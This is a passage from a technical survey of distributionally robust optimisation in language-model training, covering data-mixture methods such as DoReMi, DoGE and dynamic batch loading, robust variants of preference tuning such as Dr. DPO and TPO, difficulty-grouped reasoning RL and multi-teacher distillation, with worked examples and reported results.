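The 6.5-point gain came from the best of four proxy sizes. For the same 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 21.1% with a 70-million-parameter proxy, 22.5% with 150 million, 26.6% with 280 million and 22.4% with 1 billion. All four beat the baseline's 20.0%, but three did so by no more than 2.5 points.

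The two largest proxies also produced different mixtures. The 280-million-parameter proxy assigned 61% to Pile-CC, while the 1-billion-parameter proxy assigned 12% to Pile-CC and 33% to OpenWebText2. Xie and colleagues suspect that group DRO works less well for larger proxies. Their 1-billion-parameter proxy was worse than an ordinary model of the same size on every domain, which is a good reason to discard it.

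Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (*DoGE*, 2023) independently tested DoReMi on SlimPajama, a cleaned dataset with seven domains. They compared it with equal domain shares and their own method, DoGE, using proxy models with 82 million parameters and a final model with 684 million. They averaged the reasoning scores over six tasks.

| Mixture | Average perplexity | Worst-domain perplexity | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
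|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 16.5 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| DoReMi, small models trained for 10,000 steps | 17.2 | 56.1 | 49.8 |
| DoReMi, small models trained for 50,000 steps | 16.1 | 42.6 | 51.5 |
| DoGE, 10,000 steps | 15.8 | 44.6 | 52.3 |

With short training, DoReMi did worse than equal domain shares on all three measures, including worst-domain perplexity. With five times as much training, it had the best worst-domain perplexity of the four mixtures. The two DoReMi runs' shares differed by an average of 8 percentage points per domain, a large gap when the average share is 14%.

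When all domains had equal shares, the perplexities in this test ranged from 4 on GitHub to 49 on C4, a collection of web pages. Code is usually much easier to predict than web text. By comparison, the baseline figures of Xie and colleagues are oddly uniform, corresponding to perplexities between 4.9 and 5.5 on all 22 domains, from code to court opinions and emails. I trust their downstream scores more than their per-domain results.

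In a larger comparison, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, 2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from 17 domains of The Pile. Average accuracy over 13 tests was 45.8% with human-chosen domain shares, 47.9% with DoReMi, and 47.8% when training only on Pile-CC, the web-crawl domain. Most of DoReMi's gain on The Pile may therefore come from using more web text, which a developer could try without DRO.

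Shares may also not transfer between tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose a dataset is half web text and half code by token count, and a new tokeniser splits the code into 50% more tokens. The same text is now 40% web and 60% code, so a developer who kept the 50–50 split would include less code than before. Xie and colleagues mention that domain shares depend on the tokeniser, but they used a single tokeniser throughout, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

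### Dynamic batch loading in Sheared LLaMA

Adjusting the mixture while the final model trains avoids the transfer problem. Xia, Gao and colleagues did this in *Sheared LLaMA* (2023) for models made by pruning, which means removing parts of a larger network. They cut Meta's LLaMA2 from 7 billion parameters to 2.7 billion or 1.3 billion, then continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens from RedPajama, a dataset with seven domains.

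Pruning had damaged the model unevenly. With the original mixture, the loss on GitHub fell below what an ordinary model of that size would reach, while the loss on C4 stayed well above it. Their remedy, dynamic batch loading, has four parts:

1. Estimate a reference loss for each domain. Xia and colleagues measured the losses of LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, fitted a curve of loss against size, and read off the value for a smaller model.
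2. At regular intervals, measure the pruned model's loss on held-out text from each domain.
3. Multiply each domain's share by $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which its loss exceeds the reference loss, or zero if it doesn't. Rescale the shares to add up to 1.
4. Draw the next batches of training text with these shares.

For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reference losses were 0.746 on GitHub and 2.125 on C4. If the model's losses were 0.70 and 2.325, GitHub's factor would be 1 and C4's would be $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. Over all of continued pretraining, C4 made up 49% of the text, compared with 15% in the original mixture.

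The update is almost the same as DoReMi's, but Xia and colleagues had a different purpose. They wanted every domain to reach its reference loss at about the same time, so that no training text was wasted on domains that had already recovered. Once all the losses are at or below their references, every factor is 1 and the shares stop changing, whereas DRO would go on lowering the highest excess loss. A model that reached all seven references would also match them on every mixture of the seven domains, which is a DRO-style guarantee, but the algorithm does not ensure that a model reaches them.

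Models trained with dynamic loading did better on downstream tasks than models trained on the original mixture, but they were trained on less code. GitHub's share of the data fell from 4.5% to 0.8% for the larger model, which scored 4.9% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, a model of similar size, scored 10.4%. Xia and colleagues say their model trails those known to have been trained on more code.

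If a family of models already exists in several sizes, dynamic loading needs no extra models, and fitting the curves took less than four GPU-hours. Without such a family, the developer can use the unpruned model's losses as references, which gave slightly worse results. The method also needs held-out text from each domain, and the developer has to choose how often to update the shares.

### Predicting the loss of a mixture

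Most later methods drop the worst-case objective. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) give one reason in their survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*. A mixture chosen using a proxy model suits the final model only to the extent that the two models are similar, so the developer has to repeat the search whenever the model, the training settings or the set of domains changes.

The alternative is to predict how good a mixture will be. RegMix, for example, trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts validation loss from each data source's share of the mixture, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. It assumes that mixtures keep their ranking as models and datasets grow.

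That assumption can fail. AutoScale, another method in the survey, models the loss on domain $i$ as a power of the number of tokens that the model gets from it. Take two domains and ignore what they teach about each other. If the losses, apart from a constant, are

$$(k N)^{-0.5} \;\text{ for code} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big((1-k) N\big)^{-0.2} \;\text{ for web text},$$

where $k$ is the share of code and $N$ the total number of tokens, the best $k$ is 45% at $N = 100$ and 24% at $N = 10{,}000$. Code pays off quickly and then has less left to teach. Yuan and colleagues observed a real case, in which the ranking of domains at a small scale reversed with ten times as much data.

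DoReMi does not rely on such extrapolation, which helped in one test. When Yuan and colleagues restricted the domains to GitHub and a collection of emails from the company Enron, RegMix scored 33.2%, human-chosen shares 37.7% and DoReMi 38.2%. Their own method, ByDoRe, learns a probability distribution over mixtures, adjusting it to lower the loss on validation text. It scored 38.4% in this test and had the highest average on the full set of domains (48.5%), where its search took about a ninetieth of DoReMi's computation.

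The newest methods mostly optimise for tasks that the developer specifies. *Olmix* (2026), whose mixing method was used to develop the open model Olmo 3, looks for mixtures that give strong downstream performance. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) estimates the quality of a mixture by merging existing models, and balances general language, mathematics and code. *LinMix* (2026) tunes the shares of up to 288 fine-grained domains on a benchmark's training questions and reports accuracy on held-out questions from the same benchmark. These procedures are sensible when the developer knows the tasks, but they provide little evidence about text that the developer did not expect.

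### Worst-case weights over tasks

*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) applies group DRO to the test tasks instead of the training domains. It raises the task weights for tasks on which the model is improving slowly, and the domain weights for training domains whose gradients point in a direction that helps those tasks.

GRAPE measures progress on each task as the relative drop in loss at each step. If the loss on one task falls from 3.00 to 2.97 and on another from 1.00 to 0.98, the first has improved by 1% and the second by 2%. The first task therefore gains weight, although its loss fell further in absolute terms. GRAPE uses this measure instead of DoReMi's reference model.

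On six reasoning benchmarks, models with 0.7 billion parameters averaged 48.1% with equal shares, 48.7% with DoGE and 49.6% with GRAPE. GRAPE beat equal shares on all six tasks, while DoGE did so on only three, so the worst-case weights spread the gains more evenly. Updating both sets of weights every 100 steps added about 15% to the gradient computations and 25% to peak memory. The developer also needs validation data for every task and has to set two regularisation strengths and two update intervals.

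GRAPE's uncertainty set consists of mixtures of the named tasks, so its intended guarantee applies when a developer knows the possible tasks but not their proportions. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies DRO to a similar choice in distillation, where a small model learns from several expert models.

### Domains missing from the training text

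DoReMi cannot choose a mixture to suit a domain that is absent from the training data, but DoGE can if the developer has some text from that domain. Like Lookahead-DRO, DoGE uses gradient products to find the training domains that help most with the target domain, and gives them more weight.

To test this, Fan and colleagues removed each SlimPajama domain in turn, used 50 million tokens from the removed domain to guide the mixture of the other six, and then trained a model with 124 million parameters. The table shows perplexity on the removed domain. The last column gives the result for training on equal shares of all seven domains.

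| Removed domain | Equal shares of the other six | DoGE shares of the other six | Equal shares, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 89.6 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| GitHub | 6.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Wikipedia | 58.0 | 53.9 | 17.6 |

For C4, the right mixture of other sources did better than equal shares that included C4, because SlimPajama has a second large collection of web pages. No mixture of other sources could replace Wikipedia. In a similar test with languages, models trained on English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Italian had lower perplexity on eight other languages with GRAPE than with DoGE or equal shares. The eight included Turkish, which is unrelated to all six training languages.

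Both tests gave the method samples of the target text, so they show good domain adaptation rather than robustness to an unknown domain. The original DoReMi experiment is still the closest this line of work has come to a test on an unknown distribution, because its five downstream tasks were not used to choose the mixture. However, those tasks were not far from the training text. For example, TriviaQA, on which accuracy rose from 24.6% to 34.9%, draws on Wikipedia, which made up 7% of the DoReMi mixture.

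A stricter test would exclude a domain from both training and tuning, then compare DoReMi with the default mixture and with equal shares on that domain. Fan and colleagues had held-out domains for this comparison but left DoReMi out because it cannot target a domain it does not train on, although a developer who doesn't know the test domain cannot target it either.

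## DRO in preference tuning, reasoning and distillation, 2024 onwards

After pretraining, developers train a language model further so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Much of this training uses preference data, which consists of prompts with two responses each and a label for the response that a person or another model preferred. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model to predict these preferences and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, it computes a margin

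$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference tuning and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log probability of the preferred response by 4 and lowers that of the rejected one by 6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then 1 and the loss is 0.31.

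DPO minimises the average loss over the training pairs, so it is a form of ERM. It assumes that future users' prompts and preferences will resemble those in the training data. DRO versions of DPO relax different parts of this assumption.

### Users with different preferences

Suppose 80% of the people labelling a dataset prefer blunt answers, 20% prefer gentle ones, and the prompts don't reveal who is asking. DPO's average loss is lowest when the margin in favour of the blunt answer is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The loss is then 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Training on the worst group's loss would instead bring the margin to 0, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. This treats the groups equally but satisfies neither, because the model would be no more inclined towards either style than it was before tuning.

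Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this stalemate by adding the group's name or description to the prompt, so that one model can learn both styles. They then minimise the DPO loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x_g,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D_g}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)\right]$$

Here $D_g$ is the data from group $g$ and $x_g$ is the prompt with the group information attached. The worst-case objective still matters because the groups share one model, and some have less data or are harder to learn. The groups can be tasks or topics instead of people.

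The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, as in group DRO for classifiers. The method therefore covers changes in the mixture of users at test time, but not changes in any group's prompts or preferences. Unlike the classifiers, this model needs the user's group in its prompt.

Training uses the exponentiated-gradient update from group DRO but draws pairs in their natural proportions. To compensate, it divides each pair's loss by its group's share of the data, so the loss for a pair from a group with 5% of the data is multiplied by 20 before the group weight is applied. Ramesh and colleagues proved convergence for certain losses. They also proved that the game between the model and the group weights has an equilibrium when training is limited to the last layer and the reference model gives all responses equal probability.

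Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on global opinion data divided into groups. Compared with ordinary preference tuning, their method significantly improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the differences between group losses. Measuring the worst group directly tests the shift that the method covers, because a population could consist entirely of that group. The method needs a group label for every training pair and one extra step size, and adds little computation. They acknowledge that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they also explore a compromise between the average and worst-case objectives.

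*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does not use groups. Its two methods, WDPO and KLDPO, use an uncertainty set of preference models around the one that produced the training labels. WDPO defines this set with the Wasserstein distance and KLDPO with the KL divergence. Both are meant to produce a model that still does well if its users' preferences differ somewhat from those of the people who labelled the data.

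### Wrong preference labels

A pair can also have a high loss because someone labelled it wrongly. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, tested DPO on film reviews by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in part of the training data. Swapping 10% or 30% of the pairs slowed progress in training and significantly reduced performance. With 40% swapped, lowering $\beta$ did not restore the performance reached on clean data.

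Their remedy, Dr. DPO, replaces the average DPO loss $\ell$ with

$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\right],$$

where the average is over the training pairs and $\beta'$ is a new setting. Each pair's influence on training is proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$, so pairs with high losses count for less. DRO with a KL ball does the opposite, giving each pair a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$. For four pairs, with $\tau$ and $\beta'$ both set to 1, the weights are:

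| Pair | Loss | Weight in KL-ball DRO | Weight in Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 7% | 36% |
| B | 0.3 | 8% | 33% |
| C | 0.5 | 10% | 27% |
| D, perhaps with swapped responses | 2.5 | 74% | 4% |

Dr. DPO's formula selects the most favourable distribution in a KL ball around the training pairs, although Wu and colleagues describe the method as optimising against the worst case. In the example, the average loss is 0.88 and the Dr. DPO objective is 0.58. An objective below the average loss cannot be an upper bound on the test loss, so the DRO guarantee does not apply. The method is closer in purpose to the outlier removal in DORO, though DORO still concentrates on the hardest remaining examples.

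Downweighting pairs with high losses is sensible if those pairs are labelling errors, but harmful if they come from a minority with different tastes. A model trained mostly on the majority's preferences can have high losses on both kinds of pair. Dr. DPO therefore assumes that the test preferences are a cleaner version of the training preferences.

Wu and colleagues report substantially better text and response accuracy on both noisy and clean data. The method needs no group labels and adds one line of code and one new setting, $\beta'$. Lower values of $\beta'$ further reduce the influence of doubtful pairs.

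They also interpret $\beta$ in ordinary DPO as setting how far the model may move from the reference model. If the reference model learned from poor text, the tuned model should move further from it, which means a smaller $\beta$. In their experiments, a model that started from entirely low-quality reviews did better with $\beta = 0.01$ than with 0.1. This too differs from worst-case training, since the model moves within the permitted distance to raise its reward.

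In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) independently compared these methods on questions about European financial regulation. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 359 preference pairs, then had three other models grade its answers to 100 new questions from 1 to 5. The untuned model scored 1.96, DPO 2.09, Dr. DPO 2.07 and group robust preference optimisation 2.06. DPO and the group robust method both had an F1 score of 0.229 for citing the right legal provisions, and Dr. DPO had 0.223. The test questions came from the same regulators as the training questions, so the experiment shows that neither robust method improved on DPO without a distribution shift, but does not test robustness to one.

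### Preferences, prompts and groups together

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, allow three things to change at once: the proportions of the groups, the prompts within each group, and the preference labels. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\omega} \; \sum_g \omega_g \; \max_{Q_g} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right) + \rho\,\max(m,0)\right],$$

where $\omega$ contains the group shares, $Q_g$ is a possible distribution of prompts in group $g$, and $\rho$ limits the change in labels. Each kind of change has its own limit.

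The last term comes from assuming that a label is wrong with probability up to $\rho$. Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss on a pair by increasing the margin, so it can become extremely confident about a weak preference. With the extra term, the best margin is $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, which is 4.6 for $\rho = 0.01$ and 2.2, or 90% confidence in the label, for $\rho = 0.1$. At $\rho = 0.5$ or higher, the best margin is 0, and the model learns nothing from the pair.

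For prompts, Jian and Yang use a Wasserstein ball. Instead of changing words, they alter the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model. The altered vectors need not correspond to any real sentence. Each training step has three stages:

1. Move the prompt embeddings slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Raise the weights of groups with high losses, keeping the shares within a fixed distance of the training shares.
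3. Update the model on the altered prompts with the new group weights.

They also proved that the trained parameters approach the ideal ones at a rate of at least $n^{-1/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group. Halving the bound on the error takes about 16 times as much data in that group. The proof covers only models that are linear in a fixed set of features.

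Jian and Yang's main experiment used short social media texts that express emotions. Each prompt was the first four tokens of a text, and the training labels favoured completions that scored high on a mixture of 20% anger and 80% fear. They sorted the examples into six clusters to serve as groups and created four shifted test sets. The first had equal group shares instead of the skewed training shares. The second replaced at most one word in each prompt with a synonym, the third changed the mixture to 80% anger and 20% fear, and the fourth combined all three changes. The table shows how accurately a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters predicted the preferred response, with average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

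| Method | No shift | Group shares | Prompts | Preferences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 / 77.8 | 81.8 / 76.2 | 83.2 / 77.0 | 82.9 / 78.2 | 82.6 / 76.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.8 / 81.4 | 81.7 / 77.1 | 82.8 / 76.8 | 82.2 / 75.9 | 81.3 / 75.2 |
| WDPO | 84.9 / 84.1 | 82.7 / 78.9 | 85.1 / 82.2 | 84.0 / 81.5 | 84.2 / 78.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9 / 77.3 | 83.0 / 76.8 | 83.5 / 78.3 | 82.3 / 79.2 | 82.1 / 76.1 |
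| TPO, prompts only | 85.9 / 83.8 | 82.8 / 80.4 | 84.7 / 81.1 | 85.0 / 83.0 | 84.4 / 79.7 |
| TPO, preferences only | 85.6 / 78.3 | 82.8 / 78.0 | 84.3 / 79.8 | 83.3 / 80.0 | 83.2 / 76.1 |
| TPO | 87.0 / 85.1 | 84.6 / 81.7 | 85.5 / 82.6 | 85.4 / 82.3 | 85.3 / 79.9 |

TPO's average accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher than DPO's under every shift, and about the same without one. The validation data resembled the training data, so the tuning used no information about the shifts. This makes the test stricter than most classifier tests, in which methods were tuned on worst-group accuracy.

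The gains do not match the theory well. Under the group shift, altering the prompts alone gave higher worst-group accuracy than re-weighting the groups (80.4% against 76.8%). Under the preference shift, it also beat the preference term. Small changes to the embeddings therefore seem to improve training whatever the test shift. The groups-only version is essentially group robust preference optimisation with a limit on the group shares, and its worst-group accuracy under the group shift was only 0.6 points above DPO's.

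The limit on how far the group shares could move may explain part of this. The training shares were 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3%. Moving to equal shares requires transferring about 32% of the probability between groups, but the largest limit that Jian and Yang tried was 20%. Their test distribution therefore lay outside the uncertainty set, as did the all-Yelp test of the first robust language model.

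The other shifts were mild. DPO lost only 4 points when the labels changed from mostly fear to mostly anger, which suggests that the two scoring rules agreed on most pairs. Gains were smaller on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where TPO's average accuracy was 89.1% under both the group and prompt shifts, compared with 88.2% and 87.8% for DPO. WDPO had beaten DPO under every shift on Qwen but was slightly worse than DPO under every shift on Llama.

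In a separate test, Jian and Yang swapped the responses in 10% to 40% of the training pairs and used only TPO's preference term. With random swaps, this term generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO, but a method designed for random errors did best. When the swaps targeted the pairs with the clearest preferences, Dr. DPO did well at low swap rates and TPO did best at high ones.

They also trained larger Llama models on a general set of instructions. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 75.4% with DPO to 79.6% with the best TPO setting. Results on most of the other five benchmarks changed little.

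TPO needs group labels, although clustering can supply them. Changing the embeddings adds about one more gradient computation per step. TPO has five main settings to tune, and the values Jian and Yang searched over form 640 combinations.

### Problem difficulty as the group

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually needs no preference labels, because a program can check the answer to a maths problem. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each answer by comparing its reward with the average for that problem. It shares the abbreviation GRPO with group robust preference optimisation, but its "group" is the set of answers to one problem. If one answer in four is correct, it scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every score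 is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply group DRO with difficulty levels as the groups. They estimate each problem's difficulty by the share of recent attempts in which at least one of eight answers was correct, and sort the problems into bins of width 0.1. A problem moves to another bin as the model improves at it.

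They tested two methods separately. Prompt-GDRO keeps a moving average of each bin's loss and multiplies the scores of its answers by a factor that grows exponentially with this average. Rollout-GDRO changes the number of answers per problem in each bin while keeping the overall average at four. The justification is that the ideal number of answers is proportional to the square root of the training signal's variance. For example, if half the problems have a variance of 1 and half have a variance of 9, the ideal allocation is two answers for each problem in the first half and six for each in the second. This lowers the noise to 1.0, from 1.25 with four answers for every problem.

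The table shows the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct. The models are Qwen3 base models trained on 14,100 maths problems.

| Model size | Baseline | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Both methods also had higher average accuracy per answer than the baseline on all six benchmarks at every model size. Five of the benchmarks were mostly mathematical, and the sixth, GPQA, consists of difficult science questions. Prompt-GDRO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA from 35.5% to 40.9%. Panaganti and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so the figures probably overstate the accuracy of all the methods.

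The uncertainty set contains mixtures of difficulty levels, so it covers changes in the proportion of hard problems at test time. Worst-group accuracy is reported only for the MATH benchmark. On a single attempt, it was 33.9% for the baseline, 37.7% for an earlier version of group DRO and 39.6% for Prompt-GDRO. The other benchmarks differ from the training data in unmeasured ways, so the gains there are empirical.

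Prompt-GDRO weights its bins by training loss rather than failure rate, so it does not focus on the hardest problems. The scores for the answers to one problem add up to zero, so they contribute nothing to the average loss at the start of an update. Much of the weight went to bins 6 to 8, where at least one of eight answers was correct 60% to 90% of the time. Worst-group training on failure rates would have focused on the lowest bin, which still held about 45% of the problems for the smallest model at the end of training. The gains support spending more effort on problems that the model can nearly solve, which may teach it more than concentrating on ones it has little hope of solving.

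Neither method needs difficulty labels or raises the average number of answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, calculating the scores took 0.36 seconds per step with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO, up from 0.04. The developer has to choose the bins, the smoothing of the averages and the strength of the weights, or the range of answers per problem for Rollout-GDRO. Panaganti and colleagues did not test the two methods together.

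### Why plain DRO failed with several teachers

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a small model (the student) writes a response, and an expert model for the prompt's domain (the teacher) evaluates it token by token. The loss is the KL divergence between their predictions. The developer must decide how to divide the training between domains, as in DoReMi, but here the division can change while the final model trains.

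Chen and colleagues used teachers for maths, code and instruction following to train a student with 3 billion parameters. They first tried ordinary group DRO, dividing each domain's loss by its initial value so that the teachers' different scales would not matter. Training ran for 150 steps, and three problems emerged:

- **Noise:** The domain with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. On 54% of the steps without a spike, the gap between the two highest losses was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. The weights were therefore often responding to chance.
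- **Spikes:** The code loss briefly rose to about 30 times its usual level. This lifted the weight of code from 0.30 to 0.56, where it remained until the end of training, although code was no longer the worst domain.
- **Protecting the wrong domain:** When they used raw losses, DRO eventually gave the whole training budget to code, which simply had larger losses. Instruction following had worsened most from its own best level, but received almost nothing.

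The spike had a lasting effect because group DRO updates the weights at each step by multiplying the previous ones. Chen and colleagues used a step size of 0.03. With three equally weighted domains, if one domain's loss is 30 times its initial value for a single step and the others are at their initial values, its weight rises from 33% to 54%. If all three losses are equal from then on, the weights stay at their new values.

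### Three repairs

The RDS-MOPD method starts from a basic allocation that favours domains whose remaining loss is large and falling quickly, then moves it towards the worst case. The repairs address noise, spikes and the definition of the worst case.

To limit the effect of noise, the program estimates the uncertainty in the leading domain's progress score, which combines remaining loss and speed of improvement. If the lead is small compared with this uncertainty, the shares stay closer to equal. For example, scores of 0.020, 0.010 and 0.005 would normally give shares of 54%, 26% and 20%, but if the leading score has a standard error of 0.020, the shares are 38%, 32% and 30%.

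To limit spikes, the program clips each new loss to between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median of the previous five. It recalculates the allocation from scratch at each update. Chen and colleagues replayed a recorded training run and inserted a one-step spike 64 times the usual size. After 40 steps, the spike still changed the shares by 0.027 without clipping and by 0.002 with it.

To protect domains that are getting worse, the program compares each domain's loss with its own lowest level so far. Suppose the code loss is 0.10, its best level, while the instruction-following loss has risen from 0.010 to 0.015. Code is the worst domain by raw loss, but instruction following is the worst relative to past performance. Starting from equal shares, instruction following would get 43% and the other two domains 29% each. This method resembles the baselined loss but does not require training a reference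 model.

The uncertainty set is a KL ball around the basic allocation, and no domain's share can more than double or fall by more than half. The set represents changes in the mixture of the three tasks, but the researchers did not test the student on changed mixtures. The following table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, for the checkpoint with the best average across the benchmarks. D³-MOPD is an earlier method that uses only the speed of learning and the remaining loss.

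| Benchmark | Fixed shares | D³-MOPD | Plain DRO | RDS-MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 26.7 |
| Maths, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 24.7 | 26.1 |
| Code, LiveCodeBench v5 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| Code, LiveCodeBench v6 | 21.3 | 22.3 | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| Instructions, IFEval | 72.4 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| Instructions, IFBench | 21.0 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.1 |

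RDS-MOPD did best on every benchmark except IFBench, the only one of the six designed to test kinds of instruction that do not occur in the training prompts. Even plain DRO beat fixed domain shares on every benchmark, but this comparison also reflects different starting shares. The fixed method set its shares by the number of available prompts and spent about 52% of training on instruction following, while plain DRO drew 20% of its prompts from that domain.

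Most of the improvement seems to come from handling noise and spikes. Removing the noise repair lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 25.5%. Removing the worst-case adjustment lowered it only to 26.2%, and raised accuracy on IFEval from 74.7% to 75.7%. Chen and colleagues ran each variant only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

In another test, they added random noise to the code teacher's predictions from step 30 onwards. Over the next 30 steps, RDS-MOPD's share of code prompts differed from an undisturbed run's by only about 1 percentage point on average. D³-MOPD reduced the code share to 18% and moved almost all of the difference to maths. The test measures robustness to a faulty training signal and does not show how the student would handle unfamiliar text.

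RDS-MOPD requires only the domain of each prompt. Its scheduling takes 0.04 milliseconds per step, compared with about 750 seconds for the training step. The main difficulty is tuning its 13 settings, though Chen and colleagues found that moderate noise thresholds worked well when they replayed the schedule.
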